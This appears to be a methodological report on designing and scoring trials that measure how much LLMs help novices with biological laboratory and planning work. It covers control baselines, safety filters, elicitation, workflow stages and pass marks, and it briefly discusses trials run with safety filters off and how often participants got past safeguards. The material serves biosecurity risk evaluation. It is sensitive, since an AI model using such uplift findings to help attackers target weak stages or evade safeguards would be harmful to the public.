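Relying only on the updated comparison can hide a large change. Suppose 10% of people can complete a task without AI, and each of five successive models raises that rate by 6 percentage points, to a final 40%. Comparing each model with the previous one gives an uplift of 6 points every time, although together the models have quadrupled the success rate. A researcher in the interview study called this a "boiling frog" problem.

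Small differences between groups are also hard to detect. With 75 people in each group, the difference between success rates of 34% and 40% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a trial would probably miss it. The same trial would almost certainly detect the difference between 10% and 40%.

But the fixed baseline becomes harder to maintain as people get used to AI. Someone who has relied on chatbots for years may be worse at searching for information than a similar person was in 2023. Taking AI away from such people could make the control group perform unusually badly and exaggerate the uplift. Control participants could also remember biology they learned from a chatbot before the trial, which would understate the uplift. Even a team that repeats an old trial under the same rules cannot recruit people who have never encountered AI.

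A trial can include both comparisons by having three groups, one with the internet alone, one with an existing model and one with the new model. But dividing 150 people into three groups instead of two increases the standard error of each comparison by about 22%. For a company that can afford only a small trial, comparing the new model with an existing one is probably more useful for a release decision, as long as other trials occasionally measure the total effect.

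### One AI model or several

Trials also differ in what they give the AI group. Romero-Severson and colleagues tested a single model, as companies usually do before a release. Hong and colleagues let participants use any LLM from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI and switch between them. Zhang and colleagues offered models from the same three companies through one platform.

Giving the AI group a single model makes sense when the trial is meant to inform a decision about that model. Giving it several is more realistic, since an attacker could compare answers or turn to another company's model when one refuses. But a trial with several models can't show how much each one contributed. In the laboratory trial, OpenAI's models accounted for about 42% of the text that participants generated, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. If such a trial found uplift, withdrawing one company's models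 wouldn't necessarily reduce it by that company's share of the text, because users could switch to the others.

Access to several models does not always make the task easier. About half of the novices with LLMs in the computer-based trial expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who lack the knowledge to judge a single answer may also struggle to choose between several.

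### Models that change during a trial

The models available to participants may change during a long trial. The laboratory trial's AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Everyone in the group gained access at the same time, so the comparison with the control group remained fair. But the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models, most of them older than the newest one available at the end.

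Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection in the computer-based trial. Only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on their results. But with so few users, the trial could easily have missed an effect.

The bigger concern is a change that researchers don't know about. One interviewee noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, although its name was the same, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If the change reaches everyone at once, the trial still gives a fair estimate, but of a mixture of versions. If it reaches participants at different times, people in the same group receive different treatments.

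Companies could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version for the length of a trial. That version may be out of date by the time the results appear, but it is still better for comparing trials than an unknown mixture of versions, because other teams can find out what the AI group used.

### Safety filters

Many AI products have safety filters, which screen conversations for dangerous content. Hong and colleagues used models with these filters switched off. This estimates what the model could contribute if someone got around its protections, while a trial with filters on estimates what the public product contributes. Two accurate trials of the same model could therefore give different results.

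Switching off the filters may not stop all refusals, because developers also train the models themselves to decline some requests. When Zhang and colleagues tested four LLMs alone on the long virology problem, two refused most or all of the prompts. The team scored each refusal as zero, which lowered the models' average and made the novices look better by comparison.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and they conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The figure does not fully support this conclusion, because it comes from what participants chose to write about their work. Some may have met a refusal without mentioning it, and others may never have asked anything that would trigger one. A log of refusals, with a note of whether the participant later got an answer, would be much better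 evidence.

Groups within one trial can also be hard to compare if they use versions of the model with different filters, as the experts and students did in OpenAI's 2024 trial. Teams should either give everyone the same version or assign the versions at random.

### Whether participants get the best out of the AI

Elicitation means getting a model to give the best help it can. The computer-based trial suggests that novices often fall well short of this. On a set of molecular biology questions, LLMs working alone scored 0.49, while novices using LLMs scored 0.25. On a broader set of practical biology questions, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. Many novices would have done better by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

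One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, on which novices with LLMs scored 0.28 and the best standalone model scored 0.21. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working with a person is especially valuable on open-ended problems. But some participants had found questions from this set online, and the team collected only one result for each of its 18 questions, so this is weak evidence that people and models do better together.

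The novices may have scored lower partly because they trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to get better results. A novice who can't tell good evidence from bad may check a correct answer and replace it with a wrong one.

Deferring more to the LLMs would not necessarily have helped participants in the laboratory trial, because the LLMs often gave incorrect advice. Participants also had to turn the advice into physical work, so they could not simply submit an LLM's answer. Elicitation in a laboratory includes describing a problem accurately, photographing the right thing and noticing when an instruction does not match the equipment.

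The way people communicate with a model also matters. Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT with video and speech, expecting beginners to prefer it. People found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to text-based o1 with a "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a report, seemed to solve these problems, but participants said that o1's long answers slowed them down.

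Zhang and colleagues also offered a deep research tool, limited to one request an hour, and participants used it in 37.5% of the tasks they did with LLMs. Hong and colleagues did not test specialised biology systems or extra software built around an LLM, and they warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case.

A trial of ordinary novices may underestimate how much AI could help people who use it well, which matters for a model that will remain available for years. One interviewee complained that studies often conflate how well people use AI now with how well they may use it in a few years.

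Teams could narrow the gap by training participants, as discussed in the previous section, or by giving some of them a specialist who helps with prompts but not with biology. They should also test the model alone on any written part of the task. If the model scores far above the people using it, low uplift reflects how people use the model more than what it can do. If the model also scores poorly, better prompting is less likely to change the result.

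### Time, teams and pay

Some conditions, most obviously time, apply equally to both groups but still affect the difference between them. The laboratory trial allowed up to 156 hours of work, with unlimited attempts at each task. The Los Alamos pilot allowed two attempts at a task that took about three days. In the computer-based trial, participants had between 1.5 and 13 hours per task, but could stop early if they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly report.

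The uplift a trial measures can depend on its deadline. Suppose 60% of people can eventually complete a task with or without AI, and AI only makes them faster. After four weeks, 60% of the AI group might have succeeded, compared with 30% of the control group. By eight weeks, the control group might have reached 60% too. A four-week trial would show that AI doubles the success rate, while an eight-week trial would show no uplift.

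A longer deadline can increase the measured uplift if the control group gets stuck. In most of the computer-based tasks, the scores of novices with LLMs improved as they worked, while the control group's scores hardly changed, so a shorter limit would probably have made the uplift smaller. Reporting results at several points in time would help readers compare trials of different lengths.

Measured uplift also depends on whether participants work alone or in teams. Suppose AI raises each person's chance of solving a problem from 20% to 35%, and a team of three succeeds if any member solves it. If the members' chances are independent, the team's success rate rises from 49% to 73%. The risk ratio is lower for teams than for individuals (about 1.5 versus 1.75), but the difference in success rates is larger (24 percentage points versus 15). So even if the AI helps each person by the same amount,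 a trial of teams could show more or less uplift than a trial of individuals, depending on the summary measure.

Teams are also more vulnerable to contamination, because one member with a chatbot can help all the others. If each person has a 5% chance of breaking the rules, about 14% of three-person teams will include someone who does. Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone, and the Los Alamos researchers kept their participants apart.

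Pay affects both effort and honesty. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $50 an hour for coding tasks and $28 an hour for the others. Most participants in the written tasks were staff who worked in person and got no reward for good results, which the researchers give as a reason to think they didn't cheat. This also gave them little reason to persist with a difficult problem. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because rewards for success can simulate an attacker's motivation but also tempt the control group to use AI.

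A bonus for success may also widen the gap between the groups if people with AI think they can realistically earn it while people without AI give up. Paying for attendance and for following the rules avoids some of this but makes participants less like determined attackers. Either way, the team should offer both groups the same terms and say exactly what any bonus rewards.

### What to record about access and working conditions

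Standard packages of control resources would remove many of these differences, but teams can make their trials easier to compare now by recording what they did. Most of the facts in the table include no sensitive information about biology. A company testing an unannounced model could give it a code name, as long as it uses the same name in every trial of that version.

| Condition | Minimum facts to record |
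|---|---|
| Control group's resources | What participants could use, read but not post to, or not use at all; any documents or human help that the team provided |
| Control group's AI | None, or the exact model and version; how the team blocked other AI tools |
| Contamination | How the team checked; how many people used AI, how often, and how many did not answer |
| AI group's models | Exact versions, the date of every known change, and how much participants used each model |
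| Safety filters | On or off; whether the models still refused requests, and how often |
| Elicitation | Training, added tools and help with prompts; the model's own score on any written tasks |
| Time | Hours available and hours used, number of attempts, and rules for stopping early |
| Teams and pay | Number of people working together, rate of pay, and what any bonus rewarded |

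## Which stages of the work are tested

A trial's result also depends on which part of the work participants do, and whether they carry it out or only write a plan for it. Work on a biological product has roughly six stages: finding information, planning, obtaining materials, designing on a computer, laboratory work, and the steps after the product exists.

OpenAI's 2024 trial divided the work differently, into ideation (roughly, finding information and planning), acquisition (obtaining materials), magnification (laboratory work), formulation and release. Participants only answered written questions about these stages, so readers told that the trial covered all five might think it tested much more than it did.

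Teams can also use the same stage name for different tasks. Anthropic's 2025 trial asked novices to write a plan for acquiring a weapon, which could include almost everything up to a finished product. OpenAI treated acquisition as one of five stages. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in Anthropic's acquisition trials was one reason the company gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level. Anthropic later added a virology trial and began recruiting PhD-level biologists. A difference in uplift between the earlier and later trials could therefore come from the stage, the participants or the newer model.

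The British government's AI Security Institute has studied both planning and laboratory work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing AI models, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the report's findings on both stages.

| Trial | Stages that participants carried out | Stages they only wrote or answered questions about |
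|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Finding information, planning | Obtaining materials, laboratory work, later steps |
| RAND, 2024 | Finding information, planning | Any later stages that their plans described |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Finding information, planning | Acquisition |
| Zhang and colleagues | Finding information, planning, design on a computer | Laboratory work |
| UK AI Security Institute | Planning, laboratory work | None reported |
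| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Finding information, planning, laboratory work | None |
| Hong and colleagues | Finding information, planning, some design on a computer, laboratory work | None |

As far as these teams have reported, no participants obtained materials from outside suppliers or went on to the later steps. There are good safety and legal reasons for this, but it means the only evidence about those stages is what participants wrote.

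### The computer-based trial

Zhang and colleagues used eight task sets, which ranged from short questions to a design problem that could take 13 hours. The design problem consisted of 2 hours of reading and six parts of 1 or 2 hours each.

| Task set | Tasks | Time limit per task | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 1.5 hours | Working out why virology experiments went wrong |
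| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours | Practical questions about laboratory work with pathogens |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours | Laboratory techniques, troubleshooting and calculations |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours | Reading papers and figures, searching databases, handling DNA sequences |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours | Very difficult questions |
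| World Class Biology | 20 | 6 hours | Research questions with up to five parts |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 3 | 5 hours | Coding problems, including control of a laboratory robot |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 hours | A design problem in six parts |

Novices with LLMs did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. They scored 0.28 on average on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.05 for the control group, and 0.41 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 0.10. The largest gap was on one of the coding problems, where the LLM group scored 0.78 and the control group 0.17. The LLM group also did better on the robot problem, but everyone in both groups scored zero on the third coding problem.

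Long-Form Virology was the exception, but even there the results varied between parts in ways the overall score doesn't show. The groups did equally well on the first part, the AI group did better on the fourth, and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth. With about 15 people, some of this variation is probably chance. But if AI helps with some parts of a design problem and hinders others, two research teams that tested different parts could reach opposite conclusions.

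Four of the sets had results from experts who could use the internet but not LLMs. Novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three, including the Virology Capabilities Test (0.28 to 0.22) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (0.41 to 0.31). The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (0.33 to 0.25). The novices had much more time, so these comparisons don't show that an LLM helps as much as years of training.

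The first three sets in the table contain 140 of the 210 tasks, and all three are largely about laboratory practice. Most of the trial therefore tested whether novices can answer questions about laboratory work, not whether they can do it.

### From good answers to laboratory ability

Someone who can explain why an experiment failed may not be able to run it successfully. A test question describes the problem, usually in an expert's vocabulary, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink point out in *Long-Form Tasks* that most evaluations consist of short questions, and they propose testing AI on longer scientific tasks instead. Longer tasks are closer to what an assistant does over a whole experiment, although a written task still leaves out the physical work.

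Participants in the computer-based trial were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with LLMs scored about 0.45 on average and those without about 0.35. Someone that sure of a wrong answer might spend several days in the laboratory acting on it. But people in a laboratory have more chances to correct themselves, because a failed experiment shows them that something went wrong, which a question set doesn't.

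The laboratory trial shows how hard it is to predict which stages will be difficult. Hong and colleagues expected novices to struggle with cell culture because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group succeeded without AI or a teacher. Cloning was much harder than they expected, partly because of the digital work it involved. Participants had to analyse DNA sequences and choose materials from a list, and the LLMs often got both wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

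The divide between computer work and physical work is less clear than the two February trials suggest, because some laboratory tasks include a design step that can fail before the physical work begins. If a team reports only that participants failed at cloning, readers can't tell whether the participants needed a better model or more manual skill.

The British findings also cover two different abilities. Transformer reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols for recovering a virus than those with only the internet, and that the institute tested this in a laboratory. A laboratory test is stronger evidence than a grader's opinion that a protocol looks sensible. But a protocol that works when a skilled scientist follows it may not work for the novice who wrote it.

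The second finding is that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is about physical work, but it does not by itself establish uplift, because some novices might have succeeded without AI, as many did at cell culture. Hong and colleagues list the institute's work among hands-on studies that were small, short or both. To compare it with their trial, a reader would need to know its tasks, its number of participants and its control group's success rate.

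### Ten novices and a harmless bacterial task

The Los Alamos pilot tested one piece of laboratory work from start to finish. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked participants to put a supplied piece of DNA into laboratory bacteria and get the bacteria to make a harmless protein. Participants had two attempts at the three-day task.

| Result | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
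| Passed day 2, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day 3, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Staff confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The paper's text mentions only one control participant who succeeded on the second attempt, but its list of individual results shows two, which fits the total of three.

Five of the six people who failed their first attempt failed on day 2. Most of the AI group's apparent advantage also arose that day, though with so few people it could easily be chance. Day 2 involved several procedures, so the breakdown by day does not show which one caused the failures.

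The last row matters because one person in each group finished all three days without producing any protein that staff could detect. A team that defined success as finishing the procedure would have counted both as successes. The right definition depends on whether the team wants to test if people can follow a procedure or if they can make a usable product.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future trials divide the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. In their pilot, only one of the five control participants reached day 3 on the first attempt. Two more reached it on the second, but the other two never did, so there is no data on how they would have done that day. If staff had given everyone suitable bacteria at the start of each day, all ten participants could have attempted every part.

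### Five surrogate tasks and the gaps between them

The laboratory trial partly divided the work this way. Its five surrogate tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and measurement of genetic material. The middle three formed the core workflow. Pipetting was preparation, and measurement was a separate analytical skill.

Some tasks depended on others. Participants had to pass a pipetting test before starting any other task, although those who had not passed by day 10 could move on anyway. They could attempt several of the later tasks in parallel, but had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production. The measurement task opened only at session 23 of 39, for logistical reasons, so participants had less time for it.

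These rules can make AI look helpful at a stage where it adds nothing. About 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture. If a fifth of the successful people in each group had then managed virus production, they would have made up 14% of the whole AI group and 11% of the whole control group, and the difference would have come entirely from cell culture.

Comparing only the people who got past cell culture creates another problem, because random assignment makes only the full groups comparable. If AI helped weaker participants through cell culture, the AI group would contain more weak participants at the next stage, and AI could look useless or even harmful there. Teams should report results both for everyone and for those who reached each stage, since neither is enough alone.

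The trial also left out some of the work a real project would need. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so participants did not have to set one up or obtain supplies. They did have to choose the right items from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, which tested whether they knew what they needed. The cloning task was also simpler than many real ones.

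Participants also didn't join the steps together. The team supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants didn't have to use what they had made in the cloning task. Partly for safety, the team deliberately chose tasks whose products did not fit together. But this also meant that a flaw in one product could not ruin the next stage. In a real project, someone might discover at the third stage that the product of the first was unusable and have to start again.

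All surrogate tasks involve these compromises. Romero-Severson and colleagues say a good task should be safe even when people make mistakes, hard enough that few controls finish, similar to what the imagined attacker would do, divided into segments, and possible to score objectively. These aims can conflict. A harmless task may have many more tutorials and videos than a dangerous one, which helps the control group. The text used to train LLMs may also cover it better, which helps the AI group. It is hard to know in advance which effect is larger.

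If a task is too easy, they suggest adding obstacles such as a time limit, missing supplies or mislabelled samples, which people without AI might struggle to diagnose. This would help researchers study how AI assists people, but it could exaggerate how much AI assists them if the team picks obstacles because AI can overcome them. It would be safer to choose obstacles that the imagined attacker would plausibly face, and to do so before testing whether AI helps with them.

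### Why separate successes do not add up to overall success

The simplest way to combine stages is to multiply their pass rates, as the Los Alamos results show. Four of five controls passed day 1, one of those four passed day 2, and that person passed day 3. Multiplying 80%, 25% and 100% gives 20%, the share who finished on the first attempt. This always works when each rate is the share who passed among those who had completed the previous stage.

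When everyone attempts every stage separately, multiplying the stages' success rates doesn't generally give the share of people who succeed at all of them. To decide how many people to recruit, Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations and assumed that 53% of controls would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. Multiplying these gives 13%, but the team expected 18.8% to succeed at all three.

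The difference comes from an assumed correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, meaning that people who succeed at one are more likely to succeed at the other. This is reasonable, because both tasks require keeping cells healthy. For two tasks with success rates *p* and *q* and a correlation of *r*, the share of people who succeed at both is:

*p* × *q* + *r* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × *q* × (1 − *q*))

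Out of 100 controls, 53 would succeed at cell culture and 42 at virus production. If the two were unrelated, about 22 people would manage both. With a correlation of 0.40, about 32 would. The team treated cloning as unrelated to the other tasks, so 58.5% of those 32 people, or about 19, would manage all three.

Under other assumptions, the same three success rates are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 42% of people completing all three tasks. The figure would be 42% if everyone who succeeded at virus production also succeeded at the other two tasks. It could be 0% if the people who succeeded at one task mostly failed at another, perhaps because they had no time for both.

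Correlation between the tasks also changes the expected uplift. The team assumed success rates of 58%, 85.5% and 63% for the AI group. These multiply to 31%, but the team expected 40.4% to finish after allowing for the correlation. AI would then multiply the overall success rate by about 2.1, compared with 2.4 if all the tasks were unrelated.

In the actual trial, far fewer people finished than the team had expected, but success was even more concentrated in the same people than expected. Of the 76 controls, 14 succeeded at cloning and 9 at virus production. If these successes had been unrelated, one or two people would have managed both, but five completed the whole workflow. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the assumption that cloning skill is unrelated to skill at the other tasks was wrong. Some participants may have been more careful or persistent at everything. Estimating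 the overall completion rate from the separate tasks would have given a figure that was far too low.

Small improvements at several stages can also combine into a large one. If AI raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% at each of five independent stages, the chance of completing all five rises about two and a half times, from about 3% to 8%. A small trial of any single stage could easily miss the improvement at that stage.

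### What a result of no uplift rules out

A trial can find no uplift in completing a whole workflow even if AI helps with some of its stages. In a hypothetical project with two independent stages, AI raises success at the first from 10% to 60%, but only 2% of people succeed at the second, with or without AI. Overall success rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. In a trial with 75 people per group, there would be a 40% chance that nobody in the AI group finished, and the researchers would probably report no difference.

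That result is fairly reassuring about people working alone, because the second stage would still stop almost everyone. It is much less reassuring if people can get around that stage, since someone who hired a competent specialist for it would have a 60% chance of success with AI and 10% without. A later model that helped with the second stage would also make the existing help with the first much more valuable. Readers would have no warning of either risk if the team reported only overall completion.

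A trial also tests only the route its designers chose. Hong and colleagues let participants choose their own methods but gave everyone the same goals. An AI might help more by suggesting an easier project or helping with a stage the trial left out. The written acquisition trials suggest that this is possible, though they can't show that the plans would have worked.

Omitting stages can also make a trial's results look more worrying than they should. Someone who completes every task in a well-stocked laboratory has not shown that they could equip one, and Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could carry out a complete project on their own. If obtaining materials stops nearly everyone, even large uplift in the laboratory may change little. A result for one stage is best read as evidence about that stage and then combined with explicit assumptions about the others.

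### What to record about stages

Much of this information is safe to share because stage names alone reveal little about how to do the work. A detailed account of where AI helped most could be more sensitive, so a team might publish the first three items below and give the rest only to trusted evaluators:

- which of the six stages the trial covered, and whether participants did the work, wrote a plan or answered questions;
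- which stages the team left out, and what it supplied at the start of each stage it included;
- which tasks had to come first, when each one opened, and whether people could continue after failing;
- how many people in each group attempted each stage and how many succeeded, including how many succeeded at each combination of stages;
- whether participants had to use the product of one stage in the next;
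- which part of the real work each surrogate task represents, and the most important ways in which it is easier or harder.

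## How success is scored

Teams that test the same stage of the work may still score it differently. In a laboratory, staff usually measure what a participant has made and compare the measurement with a pass mark. Teams can check answers to questions against a key, but they need experts to mark written plans using a rubric (a marking scheme). All three methods involve choices that change the result, and readers can get very different impressions of one trial depending on which score they see.

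### One trial, many scores

For most tasks in their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues recorded both full success and partial progress, which meant reaching an intermediate milestone. In cell culture, for example, participants had to keep cells healthy through one round of growth to reach the milestone and through three to succeed fully.

| Task | Milestone, control group | Milestone, AI group | Full success, control group | Full success, AI group |
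|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | – | – | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measurement of genetic material | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| Core workflow | – | – | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core workflow (cell culture, cloning and virus production), compared with five of the 76 controls. Someone who saw only this result would think that AI did not help, but the success rate for cell culture was about a quarter higher in the AI group. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the one for full success at cell culture comes close.

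The AI group looks better still when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them and behind at the final step of cloning.

The 22 comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they are not independent. The same people appear in all of them, and anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the four before it. If a few more people in the AI group start a task, the group may stay ahead for several steps without any further help from AI. The first step of each task was also just the participant's own report of having started. Hong and colleagues' statistical model uses only the furthest step each person reached. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, which suggests a benefit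 but leaves real doubt.

AI also seemed to save time on cell culture, but the amount depends on how it is calculated. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31 and half of the control group by about day 45, a difference of two weeks. Hong and colleagues emphasise a smaller figure of six days, which is the difference between the groups in the average time people went without succeeding during the 53-day task. That average includes people who never succeeded.

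Part of the six-day difference arose because more people in the AI group succeeded, not because they worked faster. If successful participants in both groups had taken 28 days on average, the AI group's higher success rate alone would have produced a difference of more than three days.

A trial can be scored in many ways, so it matters which score the team chose before seeing the data. Hong and colleagues registered completion of the core workflow as their main endpoint. They also planned to compare the individual tasks, milestones and times, but gave these less weight, and treated the 22-step analysis as exploratory. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and AI has no effect, there is still about a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. A team that chose its main endpoint after seeing the data would therefore often have a significant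 result to report, even if AI had no effect.

Teams also differ in whether they adjust their results for the number of comparisons they make. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of tasks, arguing that each task was a separate skill. OpenAI did adjust in its 2024 trial, and none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI says the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that. Two teams with identical data could therefore disagree about whether they had found uplift.

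### Endpoints that are too hard or too easy

Completing the workflow is the endpoint in the laboratory trial closest to what people worry about, but so few participants managed it that the result provides little information about AI. The team had predicted success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters it surveyed gave lower predictions, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high.

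If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, nine or ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of about five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that effect, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. Their trial was already the largest of its kind with 153 people in total, so nobody is likely to run one with 880 soon.

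An endpoint can also be too easy. About 78% of controls passed the pipetting test, so even if everyone in the AI group had passed, their success rate would have been only about 1.3 times as high. A useful yes-or-no endpoint is one that perhaps 20% to 60% of controls can reach, which gives researchers enough successes to compare and leaves the AI group room to do better.

Finding such an endpoint in advance is difficult. Hong and colleagues misjudged several tasks badly despite expert advice and pilot tests, and they suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials. Another option is to register a graded score, such as the furthest step reached, as the main endpoint, so that even participants who fail contribute information. But a graded score is harder to interpret, because someone who gets halfway through a project more quickly may still never finish it. In the cloning task, more of the AI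 group than of the control group reached the milestone, but fewer succeeded.

### Pass marks are choices

An instrument reading looks objective, but people decide which reading counts as success, and they sometimes change their minds. Hong and colleagues changed three of their marks:

- On the second day, when few people were passing the pipetting test, they added an easier milestone that allowed errors of up to 10% instead of 5%. Participants who reached it could move on to other tasks, although they had not yet succeeded at pipetting.
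- Before anyone had submitted a sample for cloning, they cut the required amount of DNA to a fifth, because the kits they supplied had limited capacity.
- After the trial had ended, they cut the mark for virus production to a fifth as well. Participants had received only small volumes of a starting material, so the team set a new mark to match what its own staff could achieve.

All three changes have sensible reasons. The last one came after the team had collected its data, but the people who made it did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have picked a mark to favour either group.

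The pass mark can affect the measured uplift even if nobody chose it to favour either group. In a hypothetical task scored out of 100, the control group scores 50 on average, AI adds 5 points, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. Only the pass mark changes between the rows of this table.

| Pass mark | Control group passing | AI group passing | Difference | Risk ratio |
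|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 84% | 91% | 7 points | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 63% | 13 points | 1.3 |
| 65 | 16% | 25% | 9 points | 1.6 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.5 points | 2.1 |

A team with a strict pass mark could report that AI doubles success, while a team with a lenient one reports almost no effect. For harmless tasks, teams can easily fix this by sharing their readings, or at least the number of people who would have passed at several different marks, so that anyone can apply the same mark to both trials.

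Changing one threshold can also make it inconsistent with another. In virus production, 14 people in the AI group achieved full success but only 10 reached the milestone, which was supposed to be easier. Staff measured the milestone by the share of cells producing a fluorescent protein, and full success by the amount of viral genetic material. After the team lowered the threshold for full success, some people could reach it without reaching the milestone. This mismatch also affects how much AI appears to help, because the two groups were level on the milestone while the AI group was ahead on full success.

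Participants who can submit repeatedly are more likely to pass by chance. If a sample slightly below standard has a 10% chance of passing through measurement error, someone who submits five such samples has a 41% chance of passing at least once. An AI that encourages people to keep submitting could raise the success rate without improving anyone's work. Teams can guard against this by retesting each sample that passes.

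### Answers checked against a key

In the last task of the laboratory trial, participants had to measure the concentration of genetic material in a sample. Staff knew the true value and accepted any answer within a factor of two. Scoring this way takes very little judgement, but a participant could pass by luck, so Hong and colleagues also required a sound calibration curve, which shows that the measurement itself worked. Fourteen people in the AI group produced a sound curve, but only eight of them also gave an accepted concentration. In the control group, seven produced a sound curve and five of them gave an accepted concentration.

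Lucky guesses are a bigger problem in multiple-choice tests. If people with AI know the answers to 40% of the questions and people without it know 10%, the true ratio is 4. But if each question has four options and everyone guesses when they don't know, the average scores will be 55% and 32.5%, a ratio of only 1.7. Open and multiple-choice questions could therefore produce very different ratios for the same gain in knowledge. Readers can correct for guessing if they know the number of options and assume that people guess at random.

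An answer key can also be wrong. Specialists sometimes disagree about practical laboratory questions, and a participant who gives a better answer than the question writer's loses the mark. If the model makes the same mistake as the writer, the AI group may gain marks for repeating it. If several experts answered each question independently before the trial, the team would find many of these problems and could report how many questions it dropped.

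An answer key only works for questions with a recognisable right answer. A participant designing an experiment or planning a project can choose among many approaches, including some the trial team may not have considered, so an expert has to judge the response.

### Plans marked by experts

In OpenAI's trial, experts scored the written answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they included all the key steps), completeness (whether they included the necessary practical details) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

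| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

In OpenAI's trial, participants scored low on innovation with or without GPT-4, and using it did not save them time. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, a level it considered more concerning. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were not statistically significant.

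An average gain of 0.88 points could mean that most experts did slightly better, or that one in five gained more than 4 points while the rest gained nothing. These possibilities have very different implications for risk, so it is useful to count high scores as well as report the average.

Another problem, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that some of the gain in completeness scores may reflect how much participants wrote rather than how much they knew. Language models write long, detailed answers, while people searching the internet don't always write down everything they find. An expert who leaves out an obvious step on paper would probably still do it in a laboratory.

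In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), experts judged complete plans. In the main part of the trial, 12 teams of three played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an LLM. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four biology experts and four security experts then rated each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws).

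Each plan received one score for biological feasibility and one for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined them into a viability score using the geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together. A plan that scores 9 and 1 gets a 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work, but the penalty is still mild. A plan with unworkable biology will fail however good the rest of it is, but this one would still score 3 instead of 1.

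Mouton and colleagues found no significant difference in viability between plans written with and without an LLM. But with so few teams, only a very large difference would have been significant. If scores typically varied by 1.5 points from team to team, the average scores of four teams without an LLM and eight with one would have had to differ by about 2 points to reach significance. They think that differences in skill and approach between the teams probably mattered much more than access to an LLM.

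Anthropic used a more detailed rubric when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. It gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders marked the protocols out of 96 points and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Number of people or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
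| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

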